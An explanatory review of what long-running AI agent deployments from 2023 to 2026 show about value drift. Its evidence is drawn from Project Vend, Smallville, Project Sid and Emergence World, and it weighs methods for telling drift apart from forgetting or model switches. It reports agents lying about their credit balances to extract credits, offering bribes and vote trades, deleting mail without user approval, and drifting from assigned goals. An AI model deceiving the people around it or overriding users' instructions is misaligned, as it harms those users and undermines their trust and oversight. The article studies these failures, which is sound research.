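# What Long-Running AI Agent Deployments of 2023 to 2026 Can and Cannot Show About Value Drift

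## What a claim of value drift says, and what can change in a running agent

An AI agent is a program in which a language model picks the next action, such as sending a message or setting a price, and ordinary software carries it out. Since 2023, researchers and companies have left agents running for days, weeks or months in simulated towns, shared online workspaces and real shops. Several reported that the agents behaved differently at the end than at the start. Readers may conclude from such reports that the agents' values had changed, which is called value drift.

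Ravi Kokku, a co-founder of Emergence AI, asked in Shaastra's *How AI agents' societies evolve* (2026) how anyone will know, six months from now, whether the agents they employ are drifting from their goals. His company, based in New York, has built several simulated towns. Answering his question requires a definition of drift and a list of the other things that can change in an agent while it runs.

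### How a long-running agent works

The model at the core of an agent consists of weights, the numbers that its developer set during training. In the towns, workspaces and shops of 2023 to 2026, the weights stayed fixed while the agents ran, unless the operator switched to another model. A day's work therefore does not change the model, and any information it uses beyond its training must be given to it as text.

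Part of that text is the prompt, the operator's standing instructions. In Project Vend, the AI company Anthropic and its partner Andon Labs had the model Claude 3.7 Sonnet, under the name Claudius, run a small vending shop in Anthropic's office. According to the part of the prompt reproduced in Willison's *Project Vend*, the model owned a vending machine, was to earn a profit by stocking popular products, and would go bankrupt if its balance fell below $0. The model also had tools, actions that the software would perform on request, for keeping notes, searching the web, and talking to customers over the office chat. The software that supplies the prompt, tools and memory is called the scaffold.

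A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. A long job overflows this window, and according to an Anthropic post quoted by VentureBeat, "each new session begins with no memory of what came before." Scaffolds get around this with persistent memory, which is text that the agent writes, keeps between sessions and reads again later. In the AI Village, a shared online workspace for agents, each session opens with a prompt that includes the agent's own memory file, according to Kozobarich's *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*. Many scaffolds also use compaction, in which a model summarizes the history when the window fills up and the agent continues from the summary instead of the full text. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) lists Codex, Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Cursor among the agents that do this, with each new summary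 building on the last.

### Six explanations for the same discounts

Anthropic reported that people cajoled Claudius over chat into issuing many discount codes, and that it gave away items ranging from a bag of chips to a tungsten cube. In a simplified version of Claudius's shop, the agent refuses nearly every discount request in March and grants most of them in June. Have its values drifted?

Value drift is a lasting change in what an agent chooses when faced with the same situation, and the change must appear in more than one kind of situation. A single afternoon of generosity does not meet this definition, nor does a habit that appears with only one customer. Five other causes can produce the same entries in the sales log as value drift.

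| Explanation | What happened in the shop between March and June | What should end the discounts |
|---|---|---|
| Value drift | The agent has the owner's rule, the costs and the facts right, but now puts a customer's pleasure above the margin. It has also begun to waive late fees and overpay suppliers. | Removing whatever in its memory carries the change |
| Forgetting | The owner once wrote "no discounts without my approval," and a summary left the line out. | Restating the rule |
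| Loss of competence | The agent still aims at profit but gets the margin wrong, so that a sale below cost looks profitable. | Supplying the correct calculation |
| False belief | The agent's notes record a clearance sale that the owner never approved. | Correcting the note |
| New situation | A rival machine opened next door, or customers learned to ask more persistently. | Bringing back March's customers and competition |
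| Switch of model | The operator or the provider replaced the model. | Restoring the old model |

An agent that loses an instruction can appear to have changed its values. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion and told it not to act until the user approved. Before compaction, it deleted nothing in any of 100 sessions. After compaction, it deleted mail without approval in 30, and in 28 of those the summary had omitted the user's rule. When the researchers restated the rule, the number of sessions with unapproved deletions fell to 13, so most of the apparent disregard for the user's wishes came from the missing rule. The remaining 13 are harder to classify. In the session the paper illustrates, the summary had also changed the task to deleting promotional mail and spam, and restating the rule may not fully undo that.

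Even with a full transcript, it is difficult to tell whether an agent failed because of a false belief or for another reason, such as bad reasoning. *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (2026) labels a failure as acting on a stale fact only after ruling out every other reading. A failure counts as bad reasoning, for instance, only if the transcript shows the agent taking up the current fact and then making a mistake. Even with these strict rules, a judge model from a different family agreed with the labels at only 0.37 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

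A change in the agent's situation is the explanation that is hardest to detect from a sales log. In a discussion of a 25% discount for Anthropic employees, an employee pointed out to Claudius that "99% of your customers are Anthropic employees." The discount rate depends on the customers as well as the agent, so if customers have a chat channel and like to bargain, discounts will increase as word spreads, even if the agent doesn't change.

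Researchers also use a related term, goal drift, which *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) defines as behavior that diverges from what the system prompt specifies. This definition covers an agent that has ignored its instructions since the first day, even though the agent has not changed. It excludes changes that break no instruction, such as a large change in the discounts an agent gives when its prompt leaves them to its discretion. Some of the divergence may also come from unclear instructions. In a simulated trading job, Menon and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini fell short of its goal under a loosely worded prompt but followed the goal consistently once the prompt specified that the budget included stocks already held.

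### What can carry a change forward

What an agent does at a given time depends on the weights W, the prompt and tools P, the memory M, the situation E, and chance. The function f(W, P, M, E) is the average rate at which the agent gives a discount under those conditions, and individual decisions vary around that average. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes two sources of this variation. Models normally draw each next word at random from a list of likely ones. The probabilities of those words also vary between identical requests, because the provider processes each request alongside other people's and on varying hardware.

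If W and P are fixed, a lasting change in the agent can be only in its memory or in what it has left in its surroundings, such as a price label, a shared document or a promise to a customer. Chance alone makes no lasting difference, since each decision is a new draw, and the situation lies outside the agent. Kozobarich reports that agents in the AI Village leave messages for their later selves in Google and GitHub accounts. A saved copy of the memory file would not include these messages. If the agent reads such material back, it works as memory and belongs in the snapshot, the saved copy of an agent's memory at one date. Customers who remember a promise and ask about it are part of the situation.

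Chance can still have lasting effects through memory. If the agent gives a student 10% off on one random draw and records it as a precedent, that note makes similar discounts more likely every day from then on.

Text alone can change the behavior of a model that otherwise keeps to its goal. In the trading simulation, Menon and colleagues found that Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash pursued their assigned goal for 30 steps under pressure to abandon it. But when the same models took over from the transcript of a weaker agent that had strayed, both generally continued in the same direction, even though their weights had not changed. Compaction does not necessarily remove such an influence. *ContextEcho*, a 2026 benchmark of long coding sessions, found that its measure of the assistant's persona changed by an average of only −0.03 from before to after compaction, over 169 compactions.

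### How repeated summarizing rewrites a memory

If memory is the main carrier, how an agent maintains it matters. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (Lam, Li and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of memory drift. In semantic drift, repeated rewriting gradually distorts stored facts. In the paper's example, a user likes mild spicy food. One rewrite turns this into "likes spicy food," a later one into "loves very spicy food," and the agent ends up suggesting ghost pepper wings. In procedural drift, a poor method becomes routine, as when a shop agent settles one complaint with a coupon and records the coupon as the way to handle complaints. In goal drift, as the paper defines it, biases that have built up in memory move the agent's behavior away from its original instructions.

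Only goal drift comes close to value drift. Semantic drift concerns the text of a memory and usually leads to forgetting and false beliefs, while procedural drift mostly concerns competence. The taxonomy is also conceptual, since Lam and colleagues ran no experiment. For goal drift they cite *Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026), whose numbers come from simulated workflows rather than deployed agents.

Their formal argument is that if each rewrite of the memory adds an error of at most ε, T rewrites can add up to T × ε, whereas checking the memory against an unedited log every N rewrites keeps the error near N × ε. Rewrites can accumulate quickly. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) gives the example of a 350-turn history that passes through at least three summary cycles in a week.

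Experiments support the premise that rewriting loses or distorts information. The summarizers that Wang and colleagues tested kept 17% of users' side rules on average. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) counts 15 runs in which a summary changed the meaning of the task's constraints and 5 in which it invented a deliverable. In *When Memory Becomes Authority*, Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested seven ways of writing memories with seven models. Of the 49 combinations, 48 recorded some third-party reports or passing suggestions as user facts, user decisions or standing rules, and the other avoided the error by storing none of the claims. In the shop, a customer's remark that staff always get 25% off could appear in the agent's memory a week later as shop policy.

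A change in memory can be legitimate. The owner may really have approved discounts in May. Lam and colleagues list telling drift from a legitimate update as an unsolved problem.

### The same-day comparison

The obvious test of the shop agent sets June beside March. With the subscript 0 for March and t for June, it computes

f(Wₜ, Pₜ, Mₜ, Eₜ) − f(W₀, P₀, M₀, E₀)

and all four terms may have moved. A probe, meaning a fixed question or task given in the same form each time, takes care of the situation. Let x be a probe in which a student politely asks for 10% off a $3 drink. The weights, prompt and tools may still differ between the two dates. The remedy is to run both sides of the comparison on the same day, with the same model and scaffold, and to change only the memory:

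Dₜ = f(Wₜ, Pₜ, Mₜ, x) − f(Wₜ, Pₜ, M₀, x)

The experimenter loads the June memory into one set of copies and the March memory into another, runs the probe many times on each set, and compares the average choices. Using copies keeps the test out of the agent's own memory. If the agent started with an empty memory, the M₀ copies are fresh instances of the same model.

Adding and subtracting the middle term shows what this buys:

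f(Wₜ, Pₜ, Mₜ, x) − f(W₀, P₀, M₀, x) = Dₜ + [f(Wₜ, Pₜ, M₀, x) − f(W₀, P₀, M₀, x)]

The bracket uses the March memory throughout, so it contains only the effect of changes in model, prompt and tools. Suppose the agent granted the probe discount in 10% of trials in March and 60% in June. If the June agent grants the discount in 55% of trials when given March's memory, memory accounts for 5 points of the rise, and changes in the model, prompt or tools account for the other 45. If it grants the discount in 12% of trials, memory accounts for 48 points.

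In practice, the bracket is often not zero. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) documents that providers can change weights, safety filters, hidden prompts or request routing without changing a model's public name. The name "deepseek-chat" has been continuously available since May 2024, while the model behind it has gone through several versions. None of the nine providers examined in the paper published enough for an outsider to confirm that the model on offer was the one in its safety documents. Chauvin and colleagues queried 189 commercial model endpoints every hour for more than four months and detected more than 30 likely changes. Their method cannot distinguish a new model from new hardware or software, but any of these can shift an agent's behavior.

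Experiments close to this comparison already exist. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compares the probability of an action given a question alone with its probability given the same question and accumulated context. *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (Dabas, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) adds a control that the formula above lacks. The researchers gave models the same professional task with no memory, with neutral memories, or with memories of a user's unrelated personal habits, such as always picking the cheapest option, and ran each five times. The habit memories pushed 38% to 83% of the critical settings toward worse values, depending on the model, while neutral memories pushed 5% to 12%. The researchers had selected the scenarios to provoke the effect, so the figures for habit memories are weak evidence of how common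 it is. The results for neutral memories show that extra text alone shifts choices a little. June's memory is usually longer than March's, so it would be useful to add a third arm with a neutral memory of June's length.

A nonzero Dₜ rules out a switch of model, a new tool and a new situation as explanations, and with enough trials it rules out chance. It does not prove value drift, because forgetting or a false belief in the agent's memory could also produce it. The probe therefore has to state the owner's rule and the relevant facts explicitly, and separate probes have to check that the agent can still calculate a margin. The claim meets the definition if the June copies still give discounts under those conditions, later snapshots behave the same way, and the pattern extends to refunds and supplier contracts.

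### Four questions for any deployment

This raises four questions about any report of drift. The first is what the agent's behavior was compared with. A snapshot of the starting memory, tested on the same day, is a much stronger baseline than the agent's own early behavior. Rath uses the first 20 interactions of each workflow as the baseline, so in a live system a provider's update at interaction 50 would register as drift.

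Between the two phases of Project Vend, the shop moved from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5, according to The Decoder. Anthropic also describes new agents and new locations in New York and London. Any of these changes could have caused a difference in discounting between the phases.

Evidence of value drift depends on how values were measured, because what a model says and what it does can shift by different amounts. An agent's diary entry about generosity, for example, is weak evidence about the prices it sets. Geng and colleagues found that after debates on moral and safety questions, GPT-5 changed its stated position in 54.7% of cases and its actions in 40.6%, while Claude 4 Sonnet changed its stated position in 24.9% and its actions in 40.0%.

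The last question is how many times the whole run was repeated from the same start. Menon and colleagues ran each trading experiment with 10 random seeds, and most models still varied widely from run to run once they had inherited the weaker agent's transcript. If an agent runs a shop only once and saves to its memory a discount that one customer happened to get, it has produced a single history, however many sales it logs afterward.

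## The first agent towns, 2023 and 2024: believable behavior over short runs

Smallville, the first well-known town of AI agents, also provides a record of only one run. In *Generative Agents*, Park, O'Brien and colleagues (2023) placed 25 agents in a small game world for two simulated days to test whether a language model with a suitable memory could produce believable characters, for games or for trying out social software. They were not studying value drift, but they noted that one agent's interests had changed under her neighbors' influence.

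### How Smallville's agents remembered

Each agent ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model OpenAI used in ChatGPT at the time, and began with one paragraph about its job, character and acquaintances. The scaffold split this paragraph into statements and stored them as the agent's first memories. It then added whatever the agent saw, did or heard to a memory stream, a time-stamped list of sentences such as "The refrigerator is empty."

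The list soon outgrew the context window, so the scaffold scored the memories to decide which ones the model would read:

score = recency + importance + relevance

Recency fell by 0.5% for every game hour since the agent had last retrieved the memory. The language model rated importance from 1 to 10 when the memory was made, giving a 2 to cleaning a room and an 8 to asking a crush on a date. Relevance measured how close the memory was in meaning to the current situation. The scaffold rescaled all three to between 0 and 1 and put the highest-scoring memories into the prompt. Each retrieval reset the memory's recency, so a memory retrieved often stayed easy to retrieve.

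Agents also drew conclusions from their memories, a process Park and colleagues call reflection. Whenever the importance ratings of recent events added up to more than 150, which happened two or three times a day, the model processed the latest 100 memories and generated three questions about them. It then retrieved memories relevant to each question and wrote inferences from them, for example that the student Klaus Mueller is dedicated to his research on gentrification. These inferences went into the memory stream, where later reflections could build on them.

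Planning kept the agents' days coherent. Without a plan, Klaus ate lunch at 12:00, 12:30 and 1:00. The scaffold had the model sketch each day in five to eight blocks, divide these into hours and then into steps of 5 to 15 minutes, and revise the plan when something came up.

According to the paper's appendix, many of the prompts include a summary of who the agent is. The name, age and traits come from the starting description, but the scaffold regularly rewrites the rest from memories retrieved with queries such as "[name]'s core characteristics." This matters for drift because what neighbors say to an agent can end up in the agent's description of itself.

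### An interview study of believability

In the first of two evaluations, Park and colleagues interviewed agents at the end of a two-day run. The 25 questions covered self-knowledge, memory, plans, reactions to surprises such as a burning breakfast, and reflections on other people. To see what the memory stream contributed, the researchers also interviewed three versions of each agent with some or all of it disabled, a method called ablation. A crowdworker who had watched the agent's life gave a fifth set of answers in its voice. One hundred raters each watched a replay of an agent's life and ranked the five sets from most to least believable.

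| Who answered | Believability rating |
|---|---|
| Agent with full memory | 29.89 |
| Agent without reflections | 26.88 |
| Agent without reflections or plans | 25.64 |
| Crowdworker playing the agent | 22.95 |
| Agent without any access to the memory stream | 21.21 |

Every difference was statistically significant except the one between the crowdworkers and the agents without memory. Park and colleagues put the gap between the top and bottom rows at eight standard deviations. The standard deviation here is the rating system's uncertainty about each version's rating, which shrinks as comparisons accumulate, not the variation among individual answers or raters. The figure therefore shows that the ranking is secure, but not how much better the answers were.

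All versions drew on the memories of the same finished run, and the researchers changed only what each could read during the interview. They did this because rerunning the town for each version would have produced different events each time. The result resembles the same-day memory comparison, except that the version without memory also lost its starting description, which the scaffold had stored as memories. That version therefore differed from the agent as it stood on the first morning.

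A larger obstacle is that raters judged how believable the answers were. They could read the agent's whole memory stream, so an answer that fit the agent's history could rank equally high whether it showed the agent's original interests or one picked up from a neighbor. The ablations therefore showed that memory makes answers more believable, but they did not measure whether values changed.

Believability remained the field's usual standard. *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (2025) reviewed 35 papers on such simulations and found that 15 relied on subjective judgments alone. *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling* (2026) warns that researchers tend to confuse validating the individual agents with validating the whole simulation.

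### Two days in one town

The second evaluation followed the whole town through a single run. At the start, only Sam knew that he was running for mayor, and only Isabella, who runs the cafe, knew that she was planning a Valentine's Day party. Two days later, 8 of the 25 agents knew about the candidacy and 13 knew about the party. Park and colleagues checked each agent's claim to know the news against its memory and found the conversation in which it had heard it. The share of the 300 possible pairs of agents who knew of each other also rose, from 0.167 to 0.74.

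These figures measure what the agents knew, and an agent can hear about a party without caring about anything new. Attendance comes closer to measuring what they chose. Isabella's news reached 12 other agents, and five of them came. Three of the absent agents cited other commitments. The other four said they were interested but had made no plan to go, so a researcher relying on interviews alone would have expected nine guests.

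An agent can also seem to have changed its preferences when it has only learned something new. Many agents at first had lunch at the cafe, and some switched to a bar after learning of one nearby. Park and colleagues attributed the switch to the growing list of places the agents could choose from.

### Isabella's interest in literature

Park and colleagues also found the agents too polite and too cooperative, and suspected that the cause was instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests. Mei, a professor, often greeted her husband formally. Isabella rarely said no to suggestions for her party, even those that did not match her character, such as a Shakespeare reading and a professional networking event. Over time, the researchers write, "the interests of others shaped her own interests." When asked whether she liked English literature, Isabella replied, "Yes, I'm very interested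 in literature!"

This early drift-like claim lacks a measured baseline, because the paper reports no answer to the same question from the first morning. Hu, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Hands-on LLM-based Agents*, reproduce a description of Isabella as a friendly, outgoing and hospitable cafe owner who loves to make people feel welcome. The description doesn't mention literature, but a fresh copy of Isabella might still have answered yes. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a well-known tendency of survey respondents to agree with whatever a question asserts. A yes from an agent that rarely says no is weak evidence of drift.

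Several things besides her values could have produced the answer. A question about literature raises the relevance score of memories about literature, and Isabella had been hearing proposals for a Shakespeare reading, so her prompt may have been full of other people's enthusiasm. The model may also have been slipping out of character. *Behavioral Assurance for Socially Deployed AI Agents* (2026) cites evidence that models drift back toward their default assistant persona over extended interaction, and *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) cites reviews in which simulated agents converge on an "average persona." If Isabella still professed a love of literature in a rerun where her neighbors talked only about football, that would rule out her neighbors as the cause.

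The evidence about Isabella's values is one sentence in which she describes herself. Her choice between a poetry reading and a cooking class on a free evening would be more informative. The interview with Klaus shows how much the wording of a question matters. He named writing and his research on gentrification when asked about his interests, but listed local politics, medication development and two neighbors' involvement in art when asked what inspired him most. The town ran only once, so even a real change in Isabella might not have recurred in a second run.

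Researchers at the time could interview agents before and after a run. Later in 2023, Kaiya, Naim and colleagues, in *Lyfe Agents*, simulated a school activity fair in which one agent wanted to start an anime club and another a soccer club. Before and after the fair, they asked all eight agents which club they would join. They repeated each interview three times, resetting the agent each time, and ran the fair six times. Fatima, who likes music, chose neither new club in her three interviews before the fair. Afterward she chose the anime club in 56% of interviews, about as often as her best friend Yi. Aaliyah, who had also started without a preference, chose it in 22%.

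This is stronger evidence of social influence than Isabella's answer because the experiment was repeated. It still doesn't show that Fatima's values changed. She had no memories about anime or soccer at the start, and the researchers counted any answer outside those two clubs as indecisive, so some of the shift may reflect her learning that the clubs existed. The researchers could have ruled out that explanation by describing every club in the question. They could also have run the fair without conversation to see how much answers change on their own.

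### Project Sid: roles, taxes and a religion

Several of the same researchers went on to work on *Project Sid* (2024), in which the company Altera put groups of 10 to more than 1,000 agents into the video game Minecraft. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) compares its own fifteen-day run with both earlier towns and lists Project Sid at four hours. The runs in which 49 agents gathered items and groups of 50 formed relationships lasted that long, but the experiments most relevant to values were shorter.

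| Experiment | Agents and length | What Altera varied | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roles | 30 agents, 20 minutes | Social module kept or removed; village goal ordinary, military or artistic | 3 per version |
| Taxes | 29 agents, 20 minutes | Influencers for or against taxes; law amendable or frozen; several modules removed | 4 per combination |
| Religion | 500 agents, 2.5 hours | Nothing | 1 |

In the role experiment, all 30 agents had the same personality and the same goal for their village. Each wrote itself a new subgoal every 5 to 10 seconds, and GPT-4o later sorted these subgoals into roles such as farmer, miner or guard. With the social module, which lets agents keep track of what others are doing, the roles became varied and mostly persisted. Without it, the agents resembled one another and their roles kept changing. The comparison isolates the effect of one part of the scaffold,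 but the persistent roles are weak evidence that any agent had come to care about farming, because the prompt told agents to keep their subgoal unless they had none or had already accomplished it.

The tax experiment comes closest to a test of drift, because it measured what agents did. At first, the law required 25 citizens to put 20% of their belongings into a community chest every two minutes. Three influencers argued for higher or lower taxes, the citizens voted on amendments, and the new law took effect after ten minutes. In one run with anti-tax influencers, the legal rate fell to between 5% and 10%, and average payments fell from 20% to 9%.

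When Altera froze the law, tax payments stayed constant despite the citizens' feedback. In these runs, lobbying changed payments by changing the law, and there is no sign that it changed the citizens' willingness to pay the current rate. Their opinions shifted more easily, with feedback and votes leaning toward whichever side the influencers took. A study that recorded only opinions would have found a shift, even though payments changed only when the law did.

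Freezing the law keeps the agents' situation constant. A frozen control would instead keep an agent's memory at its starting state, and Altera did not run one. In another comparison, Altera removed the social, goal and grounding modules together, and payments rose in the second half under both kinds of influencers. Lobbying's ability to move payments in either direction therefore depended on at least one of those modules, but the design cannot identify which.

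The religion experiment had no comparison group. Altera gave 20 priests personalities that drove them to spread Pastafarianism, a parody religion devoted to a Flying Spaghetti Monster. An agent counted as a direct convert once it said "Pastafarian" or "Spaghetti Monster," and as an indirect convert once it said "pasta" or "spaghetti." An agent that named the religion while turning a priest down would have counted as a convert. An agent's status could not be downgraded, so the total could never fall. The total's steady growth shows that the vocabulary spread, but it doesn't show that agents adopted the religion.

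### Why hours and days cannot stand in for weeks

Two techniques from these projects remain useful for studying drift. Smallville's ablations worked on saved memories after the run ended, so a researcher can apply them to any deployment that keeps its memory and can still run its model. Interviews can also serve as probes, as they did at the activity fair. Later studies repeated their simulations more often. *Realistic threat perception drives intergroup conflict* (2025) ran each of its four conditions ten times. *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* (2025) simulated 30 days of an online forum 30 times, and describes reliance on single runs as a critical limitation of earlier studies.

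The short length of the early runs is harder to make up for. A change in values counts as drift only if it lasts, and a run that stops after two simulated days is too short to check that. It also gives slow processes little time to act. Smallville agents reflected two or three times a day, so each had reflected about five times by the end. Over eight weeks, an agent would reflect more than a hundred times, and each reflection could build on earlier ones. Park and colleagues list the short timescale as a limitation and call for longer observation.

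Extending the short trends forward would not solve the problem, because Project Sid's curves had two different shapes. The number of distinct items its 49 agents collected leveled off within four hours at about 320, a third of all the items in the game. The number of converts to Pastafarianism was still climbing after two hours.

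## Emergence World: five towns run for fifteen days

Emergence World ran five towns of AI agents for fifteen days instead of a few hours. Akkil and colleagues at Emergence AI built the towns in spring 2026. Each had ten agents, and every town had the same roles, rules and starting conditions. Four towns each ran on one model: Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast, Google's Gemini 3 Flash or OpenAI's GPT-5-mini. The fifth used all four. The researchers chose these models over each company's flagship to limit costs.

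All ten agents in the Claude town survived and committed no crimes, while the Grok agents were dead within four days. The design allows comparisons between towns, but it has no test that isolates value drift within one agent. The researchers and several news outlets nevertheless describe the results as drift.

### Life in the towns

At the start of each turn, the scaffold used a database to assemble a new prompt. The prompt contained the agent's role, personality, relationships, stored memories and current needs, along with summaries of older events. The agent then acted by calling tools. The town had more than 120 of them, which let agents walk, talk, write blog posts, search the internet, hug, punch, steal and set fire to buildings. Some tools worked only in certain places. For example, agents could vote only in the town hall.

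Each agent had three kinds of persistent memory. Episodic memory automatically recorded timestamped events and conversations. The agent also kept a diary summarizing its experience. Relationship records labeled other agents, for instance as collaborators or rivals, and tracked how much the agent trusted them. Episodic memory began empty and relationships began neutral, so each agent started as a fresh instance with a role.

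The prompt also had a section called the "soul," where agents could write their core beliefs. Akkil and colleagues describe its contents as truths that override all other context. Edits to the soul could show changes in what an agent says it values, but none of the study's eleven indicators tracks them.

Agents lost energy constantly and died when it reached zero. Recharging cost credits, and each agent started with three. Agents could earn more by presenting their achievements at regular gatherings, where the others voted on who deserved a grant. They could also ask another agent for credits or steal them.

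The agents governed the town through proposals, which needed support from 70% of all agents to pass. The proposer automatically counted as a yes vote, so a proposal in a full town needed six more votes. A language model acting as administrator carried out the proposals that passed. It could amend the constitution, register a new tool, or permanently delete an agent.

### What the agents read about crime

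According to Akkil and colleagues, every agent was explicitly forbidden to steal, use violence, commit arson, deceive or hoard resources. The prompts in their appendix are less clear-cut. The warning that violence is criminal comes right after a passage listing punching and intimidation among the ways to raise "influence," one of the agent's four needs. Theft is described as illegal and risky, but only "not recommended." The ban on arson appears in the description of the arson tool, which is reserved for characters "driven to destruction, revenge, or chaos." The town's starting constitution does not mention violence, theft, arson or deception.

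Some roles also encouraged conflict. The prompt for Anchor, the conflict mediator, called for "productive conflict" and suggested physical confrontations as one method. Blackbox, the intelligence specialist, had instructions to gather secrets and "take what you can." All five towns used these roles, so the wording cannot by itself explain why one town had more crime than another. But an agent that commits a particular crime, such as punching a neighbor, may be following its assigned role.

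The prompts included evolving in every agent's ultimate goal, and Genome, the agent scientist, was told to persuade others to question their core beliefs. The constitution also allowed agents to rename and redefine themselves. An agent that gave up its early habits in the second week may have been following these instructions.

### How the towns ended

Akkil and colleagues counted a crime whenever an agent successfully punched another, stole credits or set a building on fire. The crime totals below and the time the GPT-5-mini agents took to die come from the company's blog, where they announced the results in May. The other figures come from the paper.

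| Town | Agents alive at the end | Crimes | Voting | New constitutional articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 10 | 0 | 332 votes on 58 proposals, 98% in favor | 32 |
| Gemini | 10 | 683 | Moderate number of votes, 55% to 85% in favor | 12 |
| Mixed | 3 | 352 | Most active of the five, close to deadlock | 15 |
| Grok | 0, all dead within 4 days | 183 | Few proposals | 0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0, all dead within 7 days | 2 | No votes | 0 |

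The total for the mixed town is uncertain. The paper's breakdown by agent adds up to 237 crimes, not 352. Its appendix lists 56 acts of arson by Flora, the resource strategist, while the breakdown lists 28 by Flora and 55 for the whole town. The definition of a crime may have varied. In the project's code repository, Akkil and colleagues list intimidation under the crime indicator, and one of the violations in the breakdown was an intimidation. The mixed town falls between the Grok and Gemini towns with either total, but a study of change over time would need to use the same definition of crime for every day.

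A low crime count can also mean different things. The GPT-5-mini agents committed almost no crimes, but they also failed to keep themselves alive. The Claude agents, by contrast, passed twelve measures on their first day, including a tax on inactivity and a rule that public research claims must be testable. The Claude town's busy politics could show civic engagement or just rubber-stamping, which is how Akkil and colleagues' own scale classes approval above 85%.

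### Checking the agents' claims against the ledger

Crimes left a clear record because each one required a specific tool, but agents could deceive using only speech. To find deception, Akkil and colleagues had another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, classify all 70,489 logged actions in batches of 50. They then checked every action it flagged as deceptive against the ledger of credit transfers and the town's other records. They call deceptive acts soft violations, a category that also includes vote buying and bribery.

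| Town | Flagged | Verified deception | Declared experiment | Not deception | Impossible to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 29 | 18 | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| Mixed | 28 | 12 | 0 | 7 | 9 |
| Gemini | 16 | 5 | 0 | 3 | 8 |
| Grok | 8 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Typically, an agent told several neighbors that it had no credits, was about to shut down and needed a credit, while the ledger showed that it still had some. One agent in the Grok town pleaded for a credit while holding about 15. The agents were unlikely to be mistaken, because the prompt displayed each agent's balance every turn. Akkil and colleagues also confirmed that the Grok agent kept repeating its claim, so a briefly outdated prompt can't explain it.

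The town with no crimes had the most verified deceptions. The count would have been 29 if Akkil and colleagues had included two experiments in which agents deliberately spread false claims to see how others reacted. They excluded these because it is debatable whether an openly declared experiment is a violation.

The Claude town's lead in verified deceptions is less secure than it looks in the table. Its 29 flags came from only about six episodes, because one false plea sent to five neighbors counted five times. The Grok town lasted only about four days and had four verified deceptions, or about one a day, which is close to the Claude town's 1.2 a day over fifteen days. And if all nine flags that couldn't be checked in the mixed town were real deceptions, that town would have 21, more than the Claude town's 18.

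The audit could correct false alarms but could not find deceptions the classifier had missed. The classifier received at most 300 characters of detail for each action, and technical failures caused up to 200 actions in each of the Claude and Grok towns to be counted as innocent by default. The true totals may therefore be higher, by an unknown amount that could differ between towns.

Some false alarms came from agents telling the truth. When an agent in the Gemini town complained that Anvil had stolen credits and committed arson, the classifier labeled the complaint a fabrication, although the records confirmed it. Such errors could mislead a study of drift, because honest reports of crime increase as crime does, and an unaudited classifier could make that increase look like growing dishonesty.

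The audit also found many more corrupt offers than completed deals. Agents in the Grok town offered to buy votes about 25 times and offered bribes five times. Across all five towns, Akkil and colleagues could confirm only two vote trades, one of which ended with the recipient returning the credits, and no completed bribes. How corrupt a town appears therefore depends heavily on whether a researcher counts offers or completed deals.

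### The claim of normative drift

The paper's central claim about drift concerns the mixed town. Akkil and colleagues use the term "normative drift" when an agent's behavior depends partly on the norms of the agents around it. As their main evidence, they compare the share of actions that were violations in each model's own town with the share in the mixed town.

| Model | In its own town | In the mixed town |
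|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 5.3% | 4.2% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 4.6% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0.04% |

The Grok agents changed the most, with their rate falling by about nine-tenths. Akkil and colleagues suggest that a "low-violation majority" restrained them, but describe the same town as having a "high-violation majority" when they discuss the Claude agents. The first description fits the number of agents better, since most committed few violations or none, while the second fits the volume of crime. If Akkil and colleagues can cite either majority, they can explain a rise or a fall, which makes their explanation difficult to test.

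The Grok agents' roles and the time span also differed between the two towns, along with their neighbors. The Grok town's rate covers all ten roles during the four days before the population died out. In the mixed town, Grok ran only the scientist, the capability architect and the intelligence specialist, and the town lasted the full fifteen days. A fairer comparison would use only these three roles in both towns, over the same early days.

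Roles or personal histories seem to have mattered a lot. Two Gemini agents, Flora and Mira, committed 216 of the 237 violations in the mixed town's breakdown. Anchor ran on the same model in the same town and committed three, even though its role was the one that called for conflict. Flora committed 13 times as many violations per action as Anchor.

Akkil and colleagues argue that violation rates depend on an agent's model, not its role. They cite Kade, the risk researcher, who had a rate of 0.07% when run on Claude in the mixed town and 3.6% when run on Grok in the Grok town. But Kade's neighbors changed along with the model. The mixed town's deceptions offer more support, since ten of the twelve verified cases came from Gemini agents and none from Claude agents.

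The paper also argues that safety must be a property of the whole population, and that developers should test models in realistic mixtures before deployment. This advice applies even if an agent's values don't drift, because a mixed town can expose the agent to provocations it would never meet among copies of its own model, and a developer would want to know how it responds.

### Early differences and tipping points

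The daily record suggests that the towns already differed widely on the first day, which counts against another claim, that small differences on that day grew into very different behavior by the second week. The classifier flagged 51 first-day violations of all kinds in the Grok town, 14 in the Gemini town, five in the mixed town and none in the other two. Grok agents were punching each other within hours, and Claude agents were already passing laws. If the models behaved differently from the start, the towns could have turned out this way without any agent changing.

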